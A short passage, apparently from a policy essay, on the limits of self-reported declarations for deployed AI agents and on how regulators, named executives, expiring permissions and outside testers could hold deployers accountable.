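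If no authority has to approve the launch, nobody is obliged to stop it over a poor declaration. The bank can make a named executive responsible, as British supervisors require for model risk, and set the agent's permissions to expire if a study is late. American bank examiners can ask to see the evidence behind an AI system. But a retailer with the same agent may have no examiner, and any company can postpone a deadline it set for itself. If companies published each extension and the reason for it, outsiders could at least notice the delay.

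A form also can't reveal gaps that the deployer missed or chose to leave out. Outside testers with access to the agent could find some of them, but a deployer with something to hide is unlikely to grant that access unless a law or a supervisor requires it.
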